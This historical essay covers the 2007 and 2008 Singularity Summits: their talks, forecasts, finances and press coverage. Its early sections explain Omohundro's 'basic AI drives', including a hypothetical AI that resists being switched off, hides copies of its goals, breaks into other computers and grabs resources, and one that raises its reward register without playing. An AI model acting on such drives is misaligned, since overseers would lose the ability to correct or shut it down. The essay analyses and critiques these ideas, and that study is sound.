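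According to a theorem that Omohundro adapted from economics, a system with no vulnerabilities must act as if it were maximising expected utility. This means giving every possible future a score, weighting each score by its probability, and taking the action with the highest total. If a chess program's score is the number of games it wins, an even chance of ten wins or none is worth five, so the program would choose it over a certain four wins.

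Omohundro then derived four drives that would follow from almost any goal:

- **Efficiency.** A system that wastes less can do more with what it has. It would improve its algorithms, compress its data and shift resources between its parts until an extra unit did equal good everywhere.
- **Self-preservation.** A chess program that somebody has switched off wins no more games, so it gives such futures the lowest score. It would also guard its scoring system, the utility function, perhaps by hiding copies, because a future version with different goals would stop pursuing the present ones.
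- **Acquisition.** More matter and energy help with nearly every goal. Even a chess machine might try to build a spaceship, because most resources are in space. Omohundro thought most of the frightening scenarios came from this drive.
- **Creativity.** A system would look for new ways to raise its score. Omohundro hoped that music, love and poetry might arise like this, but his reasoning only supports a search for useful new methods.

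Several Slashdot readers doubted that an AI would care about staying alive, since people care only because they evolved to. Omohundro's argument doesn't depend on the AI caring. Staying switched on helps a chess-playing AI win, so a programmer could create a drive to stay on without ever having thought of it.

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the best-known written version, came out in a conference volume in February 2008. Its main point is that a harmless goal does not make an AI harmless. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a short talk in Memphis in March 2008, describes a chess robot that resists being unplugged, breaks into other computers to copy itself and steals resources. The talk leaves out creativity, the most reassuring of the four drives, and adds some exceptions. For example, a system might change its own goals to include revenge, even when revenge would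 harm it, and then show those goals to its rivals to deter them.

The talk also discusses one way the goal itself can go wrong. If engineers tell the robot to maximise the number in its register of games won, it can raise the number without playing. Omohundro thought they could avoid this by defining the goal in terms of events in the world.

Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018) is sceptical of the argument and illustrates it with a computer whose goal is to win at chess. Ordinary chess programs pose no threat of this kind, because they contain no representation of a plug or of anyone pulling it. Omohundro invited confusion by choosing chess, but he was talking about systems powerful enough to model the effects of their actions in the world.

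A more serious problem is that the theorem allows any goal. An agent that gave its highest score to futures in which people could switch it off at will would be just as rational as one that resisted. Omohundro allowed for this, saying that agents follow the drives unless they have "an explicit payoff" for not doing so. Safety would then depend on choosing the right goals and getting them into the machine.

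### Four ways to make AI safe

Omohundro wanted to build the values people care about most into AI. Bailey's report mentions happiness, love, compassion and beauty. Omohundro compared the task to making a wish to a genie, who grants what you ask for even if it isn't what you want. He thought people outside technology should help choose the values, and he admired Bhutan for measuring national happiness instead of national product. He did not explain how to turn a value such as compassion into a score for possible futures.

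Norvig saw the same difficulty from an engineer's perspective. He had worked at NASA, where mathematicians could prove that a spacecraft's software would never deadlock, or get stuck. In an interview at the Summit, which a blog reposted as *Google's Peter Norvig discusses the Technological Singularity & A.I.* (2008), he said that the same methods might prove a program would never be unfriendly if anybody could define "friendly", which is much harder than defining deadlock.

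J. Storrs Hall, the author of a book on machine conscience, did not think AIs should be governed by fixed rules. He asked the audience to imagine applying the Code of Hammurabi, a set of Babylonian laws, to the accounting fraud at Enron. He added that a very intelligent AI with access to its own source code could change its rules. Hall proposed giving AIs something like a conscience, which could extend moral rules to new cases, and making their code public so that outsiders could inspect it. He said corporations are already superhuman psychopaths and that outside audits help keep them in check.

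Omohundro's theory supports Hall's argument about rules but raises a problem for his argument about conscience. According to the theory, an AI would look for a way around a rule imposed from outside but would protect its own goals. A conscience would therefore last only if it were one of those goals, and the question of how to make it one would remain.

Yudkowsky asked what values the ancient Greeks would have given an AI. Such a machine would presumably have stopped people from abolishing slavery and giving women rights. This is an argument against simply giving an AI the best values of 2007, especially if Omohundro was right that the AI would defend them against change. Friendly AI, as Yudkowsky had conceived it since 2001, was meant to let the machine recognise and correct its designers' moral mistakes. It was the most ambitious of the proposals, and nobody at the Summit could show how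 to build it.

James Hughes of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, whom Hibbard had wanted at Stanford, suggested controlling AI like nuclear weapons, which would perhaps mean that only governments could own it. Bailey objected that governments can be psychopaths too, and that no ban would stop everyone from building AI in secret. Hughes's plan might reduce the number of people able to make a fatal mistake, but a government that owned a self-improving AI would still need to make it safe.

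### Brooks, Norvig and steady growth

Brooks opened the Summit with a talk titled "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event". He expected AGI to come, but gradually, and into a world that had already changed. Corwin (2007), in *Impressions from the Singularity Summit 2007*, reports that Brooks drew a comparison with Parisians in the 1780s, who saw the first hot air balloons but could not have worried about aircraft noise. Brooks saw little sense in picturing today's world with one superintelligent machine added, because many people might have brain implants by the time AGI arrived. He thought that accidentally building an AGI was about as likely as accidentally building a Boeing 747 in the back yard.

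Brooks nevertheless extrapolated from past trends. Lamis (2007), in *[Exclusive] Rodney Brooks Keynote at Singularity Summit*, records him saying that a robot cart had covered 20 metres in six hours in 1978, while Stanley had crossed the Mojave in about the same time in 2005. The distance had therefore doubled roughly every two years. Brooks also predicted that the storage in a $400 iPod would double every year from 10 gigabytes in 2003. His formula gives 10,240 gigabytes for 2013, when the largest iPod held 160. People had begun to stream music and films instead of carrying them, which was the sort of change he had warned about in his balloon story.

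Norvig opened the second day. According to *Google and Continuous Improvement* (2007), he agreed that the Singularity was "a period, not a point", and he had looked for signs of it. He searched Google Scholar for AI papers containing "unlike previous" and found that researchers had been announcing breakthroughs in much the same way since 1968. He took this as a sign that no major discovery was close. The evidence is weak, because authors have reason to advertise their work as new whether or not it matters.

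Norvig's better argument was about the economy. He said that world output had grown at a fairly steady 1.6 per cent a year for a century. (That figure fits output per person. Total output grew nearer 3 per cent a year, because the population grew too.) Steady growth of 1.6 per cent is exponential, so the yearly gains get larger, but output still takes about 44 years to double each time. If technology were speeding up the whole economy, each doubling should have taken less time than the one before.

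Kurzweil replied that his forecasts of acceleration were mainly about information technology. He added that output figures miss improvements in quality. Bailey illustrates this by comparing a 1977 Apple II, which cost $2,275, or about $7,800 in 2007 dollars, with a far more capable 2007 iMac, which cost $1,149.

The first reply supports much of Norvig's argument, because computers had improved enormously without making the economy grow any faster. The second is right about prices but doesn't show that growth was accelerating. If the statistics had always understated growth by one percentage point, the true rate would be 2.6 per cent and just as steady. Kurzweil needed to show that the understatement was increasing.

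But a steady century does not rule out a sudden change. IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* covers a longer history and finds abrupt jumps in growth that came with little warning. Norvig allowed for something similar when he compared himself to someone watching a seismograph, who sees no signals yet but could still be surprised by an earthquake.

### The forecasts of Voss and Goertzel

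Peter Voss, the founder of Adaptive A.I., said that AIs would arrive "almost certainly in less than 10 years" and quite likely in less than five. Both predictions were wrong. By September 2017, computers could beat the best Go players and recognise faces, but none had anything like a person's range of abilities.

Galili lists the talk by Ben Goertzel, SIAI's director of research and the founder of Novamente, as "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try". According to The New Atlantis (2009), he had said ten years in 2006 and was saying seven by 2009. All three forecasts pointed to 2016, but no Singularity came. This does not strictly refute Goertzel, because his forecast depended on effort and he never specified how much was needed.

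Goertzel and Adams also expected to raise an AI much as parents raise a child. Goertzel planned to put virtual babies and pets into online worlds such as Second Life, where people would teach them. The programs that could attempt the work of Pell's high school student came in the 2020s, and they learned mainly from text. The venture capitalist Steve Jurvetson made a more accurate prediction. According to a blogger who listened to the recordings, he thought people would create AI by an evolutionary process that they understood, but would not understand how the result worked. Engineers ended up using a different process, but Jurvetson was right that the results would be hard to understand.

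### Attendance and the press

Bailey put attendance at "600 or so". Abate had written beforehand that more than 700 people would come, and Omohundro (2007), in *The Singularity Summit 2007*, gave a figure of about 1,000, with more than 40 media outlets. The theatre had 962 seats, and Emerson had told Abate that the organisers would be thrilled to sell out, so 600 to somewhat over 700 is the likelier range. Abate gave the Stanford attendance as 1,300, well below the 1,800 that Kurzweil's publicist had reported, but either figure is higher than the attendance at the paid San Francisco event.

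The 2007 summit got more attention from journalists, and most of them described SIAI's version of the Singularity. In his *Chronicle* preview, Abate described computers that would start improving themselves "without the approval of their former masters". Fox News reported Yudkowsky's greatest fear, that a brilliant inventor would create a self-improving but amoral AI that turned hostile. The Fox article also gave 2029 as Kurzweil's date for the Singularity, but that was his date for a machine passing the Turing test. It attributed mockery of "techno-salvation" and "techno-holocaust" to unnamed critics, although Brooks had used almost the same words in the opening talk.

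Bailey's article for *Reason* was the most detailed. He gave Friendly AI much less space than the drives or Hall's conscience. But after rejecting government ownership, he concluded that everyone should "hope for and support" SIAI's efforts to build a friendly AI first. This was a strong endorsement from a libertarian magazine with no obvious stake in the institute.

In *Singularity Summit 2007*, Luttrell (2007) had urged people to follow the event because he thought advanced AI would eventually arrive even if people tried to stall it. After reading the live blogs, he was "very disappointed" that so many of the opinions seemed superficial, and wondered whether the speakers had mainly been performing for the press.

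The researchers on the programme made the subject more respectable. One anonymous reader commented under a copy of Abate's article that if someone like Norvig took the topic seriously, there might be some reason for concern. Norvig said at the summit that he saw no sign of the Singularity, though he thought scientists had a duty to prepare for it.

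## San Jose, October 2008: a programme for business and technology leaders

SIAI held the third Summit on a single day, Saturday 25 October 2008, at the Montgomery Theater in San Jose, under the title "Opportunity, Risk, Leadership". Klein (2008) announced 21 speakers and a limit of 500 places in *Singularity Summit 2008 (registration open)*. The keynote speakers were Kurzweil and Justin Rattner, the chief technology officer of Intel. Other speakers included a manager from IBM, a correspondent from the business channel CNBC, several company founders and Peter Diamandis, whose X Prize Foundation offers large prizes for technical feats. Yudkowsky wrote in *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias, that many speakers would give only short talks this time, a format that "intrigued" him.

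The Summit had fifteen partners. Clarium Capital, KurzweilAI.net, United Therapeutics and MINE had also sponsored the Stanford event. Six of the fifteen, including the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum and Goertzel's company Novamente, had a founder, chief or editor among the announced speakers. Klein did not say what any partner paid. Some partners helped with publicity. Long Now's *Singularity Summit 02008* (2008) offered the foundation's members 15 per cent off a ticket, and Foresight Nanotech Institute's *Singularity Summit 2008 to explore future of human technological progress* (2008) publicised the Summit and a separate workshop on emerging technology.

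Daily Grail's *Singularity Summit 2008* (2008) reported "a sell-out of 500 attendees", while *Calling all transhumanists* (2009) gave the figure as 1,000. The lower number is almost certainly right. It matches Klein's limit, and SIAI's tax filings indicate that the San Jose Summit was smaller than the 2009 one, which drew just over 800 people according to Myers (2009) in *Machine Intelligence*.

### Tickets, donors and the cost of three Summits

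Yudkowsky, expecting complaints about the price, warned readers that registration "costs actual money this year". He explained that earlier Summits had succeeded with the media but not as fundraisers, so Emerson and his colleagues were trying something else. Emerson had charged $50 for the 2007 Summit, but Yudkowsky's warning gave the impression that it had been free, and one reader complained that SIAI had offered "a free lunch last year". Klein did not state the 2008 price, leaving it to the Summit's website. In 2009 a weekend ticket in New York cost $498.

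A commenter under Yudkowsky's post said the Stanford Summit cost $110,000, all paid by SIAI and sponsors. That is about $60 for each person in the hall. The same commenter said that ticket sales in 2007 had raised $50,000, which is hard to believe. At $50 a ticket, that would have taken 1,000 sales, more than the theatre had seats, and Bailey saw only about 600 people there. Some buyers may have paid more than the standard price, or the commenter may have rounded the total up considerably.

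SIAI's tax filings suggest that the 2007 Summit cost slightly less than the Stanford one, although the commenter thought it had "undoubtedly" cost more. Brandon Reinhart, a software developer deciding whether to donate, examined the filings in *SIAI* (2011) and found a reported cost of $101,577, spread over several parts of the form. Even if tickets did raise $50,000, they covered only about half the cost. SIAI could afford the rest because it had a few rich supporters. In 2007 Thiel gave the institute $125,000, Robert Zahra $123,000 and the entrepreneur Brian Cartmell $75,000, together more than three times the Summit's reported cost.

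For San Jose, donors promised to add two dollars for every dollar spent on registration, so a $100 ticket would bring in $300. The first commenter named Thiel and Cartmell as the donors. A second, apparently an organiser, replied that Thiel was among them but Cartmell was not "at this time".

The arrangement made each ticket more valuable to SIAI, but Reinhart found that 2008 was the only year from 2002 to 2009 in which the institute spent more than it received, apparently by using up money left over from 2007. The Summit first produced a surplus of its own in 2010. In February 2011, SIAI told the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011) that the event was "(slightly) revenue-positive".

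### Vinge, Rattner and Modha on machines and brains

Bob Pisani of CNBC opened the day by interviewing Vernor Vinge. Modha (2008) called the interview the highlight in *Singularity Summit 2008*. The fullest account of what people said on stage is *The Singularity will go mainstream* (2008), which the British technologist David Wood published the next day.

Vinge told Pisani that he stood by the forecast in his 1993 paper and expected the Singularity by 2030, "barring major human disasters". He thought hundreds of thousands of people were bringing it closer without knowing it, because each small improvement, for example in how people use computers, was worth making on its own. This supports his older argument that a ban would fail, since there is no single project to stop. But Vinge also said that "classic trendline analysis is seriously doomed", and advised planners to compare scenarios and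 read science fiction. He did not explain why his own date, which had relied on the trend in computer hardware, should still hold.

Rattner described a series of inventions that would keep Moore's law going until at least 2020. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In a speech that August, reported by Intel (2008), he had discussed three inventions: building transistors upwards instead of flat, replacing silicon in part of the transistor with other semiconductors, and eventually switching to devices that do not work by moving electric charge. Intel began selling chips with transistors built upwards in 2012. The number of transistors on the largest chips kept rising until 2020, although Intel fell years behind its schedule.

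A writer for Singularity Hub, whose summary Daily Grail reprinted, took Rattner to mean that computers would be at least 1,000 times more powerful in ten years. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors doubles every two years and so grows 32-fold in ten, which means the rest of the gain would have to come from better designs or from using more chips at once. Klein's announcement had also said that Rattner expected the gap between humans and machines to close by 2050. Rattner himself was more cautious in August, when he spoke of "speculation" that machines could overtake people in their ability to reason.

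Dharmendra Modha ran cognitive computing research at IBM's Almaden laboratory. According to Wood, he said that his group had simulated "an entire rat brain" at a tenth of its natural speed, and expected to simulate a human brain at full speed by 2018. IBM had actually run a "rat-scale" model of only the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The model had about 55 million simplified neurons, roughly as many as a rat's cortex, but their connections were not copied from any rat, and the model did not do what a rat's brain does.

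The forecast was also very demanding. A human brain has about 100 billion neurons, about 1,800 times as many as the model had, and the simulation would have to run ten times faster. If the computation required grows in proportion to the number of neurons, Modha needed an 18,000-fold improvement in ten years, or a doubling every eight or nine months. In 2012 IBM simulated a network as large as a human brain, but it ran about 1,500 times slower than real time. By 2018 nobody had simulated a human brain at full speed.

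### Robots, jobs and savings

Cynthia Breazeal of MIT, who builds robots that interact with people, drew applause during her talk with a video of one called Leonardo. The robot could keep track of what different people believed, including beliefs it could tell were false. A helpful robot needs this ability. If somebody has moved your keys, for example, it has to know both where they are and where you are about to look. The writer for Singularity Hub, however, called the day's demonstrations of emotion and social skill in machines "downright pitiful".

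Marshall Brain, founder of the website HowStuffWorks, talked about robots that would take over paid work, including the jobs of restaurant and shop staff, drivers, construction workers and teachers.

The economist James Miller asked how people would behave if they expected a Singularity within 20 or 30 years. They would take more care of their health and avoid dangerous activities, to live long enough to see it. More of them would pay for cryonics, the freezing of a body in the hope of later revival, because they would expect to wait decades rather than centuries. They would avoid long-term investments and would not spend years learning a foreign language if a machine was about to make the skill unnecessary.

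Miller's predictions could come true even if the Singularity never happens, as long as people believe it will. Singularity Hub's writer thought that if this belief spread, it could cause "enormous and potentially dangerous upheavals". But Miller's predictions also assume that people expect something close to paradise. Those who expected a disaster might also stop saving, but they would have no reason to pay for cryonics. In 2007, Thiel had instead advised investors to bet on a boom.

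Goertzel presented OpenCog, an open-source project to build AGI. He described a series of increasingly advanced applications, starting with virtual pets and babies, as in his 2007 plans, and leading up to a virtual scientist that could read huge numbers of research papers for its owner.

According to Timelines, OpenCog began in 2008 with a grant from SIAI and a large body of code from Novamente, and Google's summer programme for students paid for eleven interns. SIAI was therefore helping to build an AGI whose code outsiders could inspect, as Hall had wanted in 2007. Anyone could also copy and run it, including people with no interest in making it friendly. SIAI later put less emphasis on OpenCog, and Goertzel stepped down as SIAI's research director in 2010.

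Several talks had little to do with AI. Esther Dyson, a director of the genetic testing company 23andMe, compared the current understanding of the genome to knowing ninety words of Russian. Pete Estep of the Innerspace Foundation wanted to connect human memory to external storage. He called himself agnostic about whether a Singularity could come within 20 years, but he hoped for one that would join AI to human brains.

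### Horgan against Kurzweil

The science journalist John Horgan had already attacked the idea of the Singularity in the June 2008 issue of IEEE Spectrum, which was entirely about the subject. The magazine's executive editor, Glenn Zorpette, moderated Horgan's debate with Kurzweil in San Jose. *Slipping towards the Singularity* (2008) lists articles in the issue by Hanson on economics and Vinge on how to spot the Singularity coming, alongside those by the sceptics.

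In *The Singularity* (Zorpette and Horgan, 2008), Horgan conceded much of the argument about hardware. If a brain has a quadrillion connections, each carrying about ten signals a second, it performs ten quadrillion operations a second. He expected supercomputers to pass that figure within a decade, and a Japanese machine did so in 2011. But he objected that nobody knew what program the brain runs. Neuroscientists could not agree on how its signals carry information, so they had no idea how to read a memory out of a brain or write one in. Some also worried, as Vinge had in 1993, that single neurons might compute far more than such estimates assume.

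This is a good argument against Kurzweil, who expected engineers to copy the brain's design, but a much weaker one against the idea of an intelligence explosion. Zorpette wrote that every version of the Singularity has a conscious machine at its centre, but Good's argument does not require the machine to be conscious.

The neuroscientists Christof Koch and Giulio Tononi wrote in the same issue that machines would probably become conscious one day. They argued that consciousness depends on how far a system combines its information into a single whole. A camera with a million light sensors can record an enormous number of images, but each sensor works alone, so the camera has no unified experience. As a test, they proposed showing a machine a picture and asking it to describe the gist, and said no program came close to passing. Programs that can do this became common in the 2020s, and people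 still disagree about whether any of them is conscious.

At the Summit, Horgan said that progress had been flat in several fields outside computing: nuclear fusion, infectious disease, the "war on cancer", gene therapy and the treatment of mental illness. He also accused believers in the Singularity of using rhetoric "more appropriate to religion than science", which he thought could damage the reputation of science when it badly needed public support.

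Kurzweil agreed that not every technology improves exponentially. He repeated the distinction he had drawn in reply to Norvig in 2007 between information technology and everything else, and added that medicine was becoming an information technology. He had brought updated graphs from his book, with data that now ran to 2007 instead of about 2002. Wood, who had sometimes found him prone to overstatement, thought he spoke "with clarity and restraint" and had good evidence.

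The graphs could show that computing was still improving quickly, but Horgan had not denied that. Kurzweil also needed a way to tell when a field has become an information technology. Otherwise he could say that any field that stalled had not become one yet, and no evidence would count against him. Genetics was an obvious test, because machines were reading DNA faster and more cheaply every year. Horgan's *Singularity Schtick*, written for Scientific American about two years after the debate, cites reports in *The New York Times* that a decade of work on the human genome had brought few of the promised medical benefits, and that the flood of data might even have slowed drug companies down.

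Kurzweil also offered solar energy as an example. Singularity Hub reported him as saying that production had doubled every year for 20 years and was eight doublings from meeting nearly all the world's energy needs, which it put at about ten years. Between 2008 and 2018 production grew more than fortyfold, so Kurzweil was right that growth would be exponential. But this was fewer than six doublings, from a smaller base than he had said, and in 2018 solar power supplied about 2 per cent of the world's electricity.

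Some of Horgan's fields have advanced since then. Regulators have approved gene therapies, and in 2022 an American laboratory produced a fusion reaction that released more energy than its lasers delivered to the fuel. These advances took decades, which supports Horgan's view of the pace of progress, but they also show that a stalled field can later advance.

Horgan later described the Summit as "a revival meeting for the faithful". The comparison with religion was already common. Zorpette had called his introduction to the magazine "Waiting for the Rapture", and even Daily Grail, a website friendly to unusual ideas, wrote that the Singularity had a "rapture-like religious effect" on some people that clouded their thinking. The comparison best fits the promise of immortality, and Horgan was right that the support of clever and successful people does not make such a promise credible. But a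 resemblance to religion doesn't make a forecast false, and his evidence about fusion and medicine was a better argument than the comparison. The comparison also fits poorly with the organisers' decision to invite him to make his case on stage.

### The missing talks on AI risk

Two months before attending the Summit, Wood wrote in his August post *Anticipating the singularity* (2008) that whether people could steer the Singularity away from disaster mattered even more than when it would come. He expected this to be a key topic in San Jose. In his report of the day, the only speaker he credits with addressing how to make technology turn out well is Diamandis, who talked about prizes.

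MIRI lists fifteen recordings from the event, and none of their titles mentions Friendly AI or any danger from AI except unemployment. In 2007, by contrast, Yudkowsky had given a talk called "The Challenge of Friendly AI". Speakers in 2008 may still have raised these subjects in passing, and Vinge or the panel could easily have done so.

Klein had announced Yudkowsky, Thiel, Minsky and the roboticist Ruzena Bajcsy as speakers, but MIRI's list of recordings from the 2008 Summit includes none of them. Each of the other 17 announced speakers appears at least once, so at least some of the four probably did not speak. However, the list may be incomplete, because it has opening remarks for both earlier Summits but not for 2008. Modha (2009), in *Videos from Singularity Summit 2008*, reported that videos were online by February but did not say whether they covered every speaker. Neither Modha nor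 Wood mentions any of the four as speaking, but Wood also left out Eric Baum, Neil Gershenfeld and Nova Spivack, whose talks MIRI lists.

### Wood's forecast and the later Summits

Wood left San Jose convinced that the Singularity would soon become a mainstream subject, whether or not it ever happened. He predicted that in "just a few years" people would consider a long-term business plan or political programme incompetent if it did not discuss the Singularity.

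Wood's prediction did not come true on his timetable. The Summits continued to attract press coverage, including an article in *Time*, but most companies went on planning without the Singularity. His prediction came much closer to the truth in the 2020s, when businesses and governments had to plan for rapidly improving AI. They mostly talked about "AGI" and "superintelligence", while "Singularity", the word Wood had expected them to use, remained a specialist term.

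Emerson left SIAI in early 2009, and Michael Vassar became its president. Vassar was more cautious about dates than Vinge or Kurzweil. *Calling all transhumanists* reports that he gave the Singularity just under a 25 per cent chance of happening by 2040 and 70 per cent by 2060, barring nuclear war or a worldwide collapse. He also said that after the Singularity people would be as powerless as jellyfish are today.

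The Summit moved to New York in October 2009, then alternated between San Francisco and New York until 2012. Talks on the dangers of AI returned in 2009, including "Shaping the intelligence explosion" by Anna Salamon of SIAI and "Cognitive biases and giant risks" by Yudkowsky. The 2010 speakers included Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, who founded the AI company DeepMind that year.

In December 2012 SIAI sold the Summit to Singularity University, a school for executives and entrepreneurs that Diamandis had announced on stage in San Jose. Joshua Fox, quoted in Timelines, welcomed the sale because he thought the Summit "was always off-topic" for the institute and suited the university better. The university did not continue the Summit in its original form.
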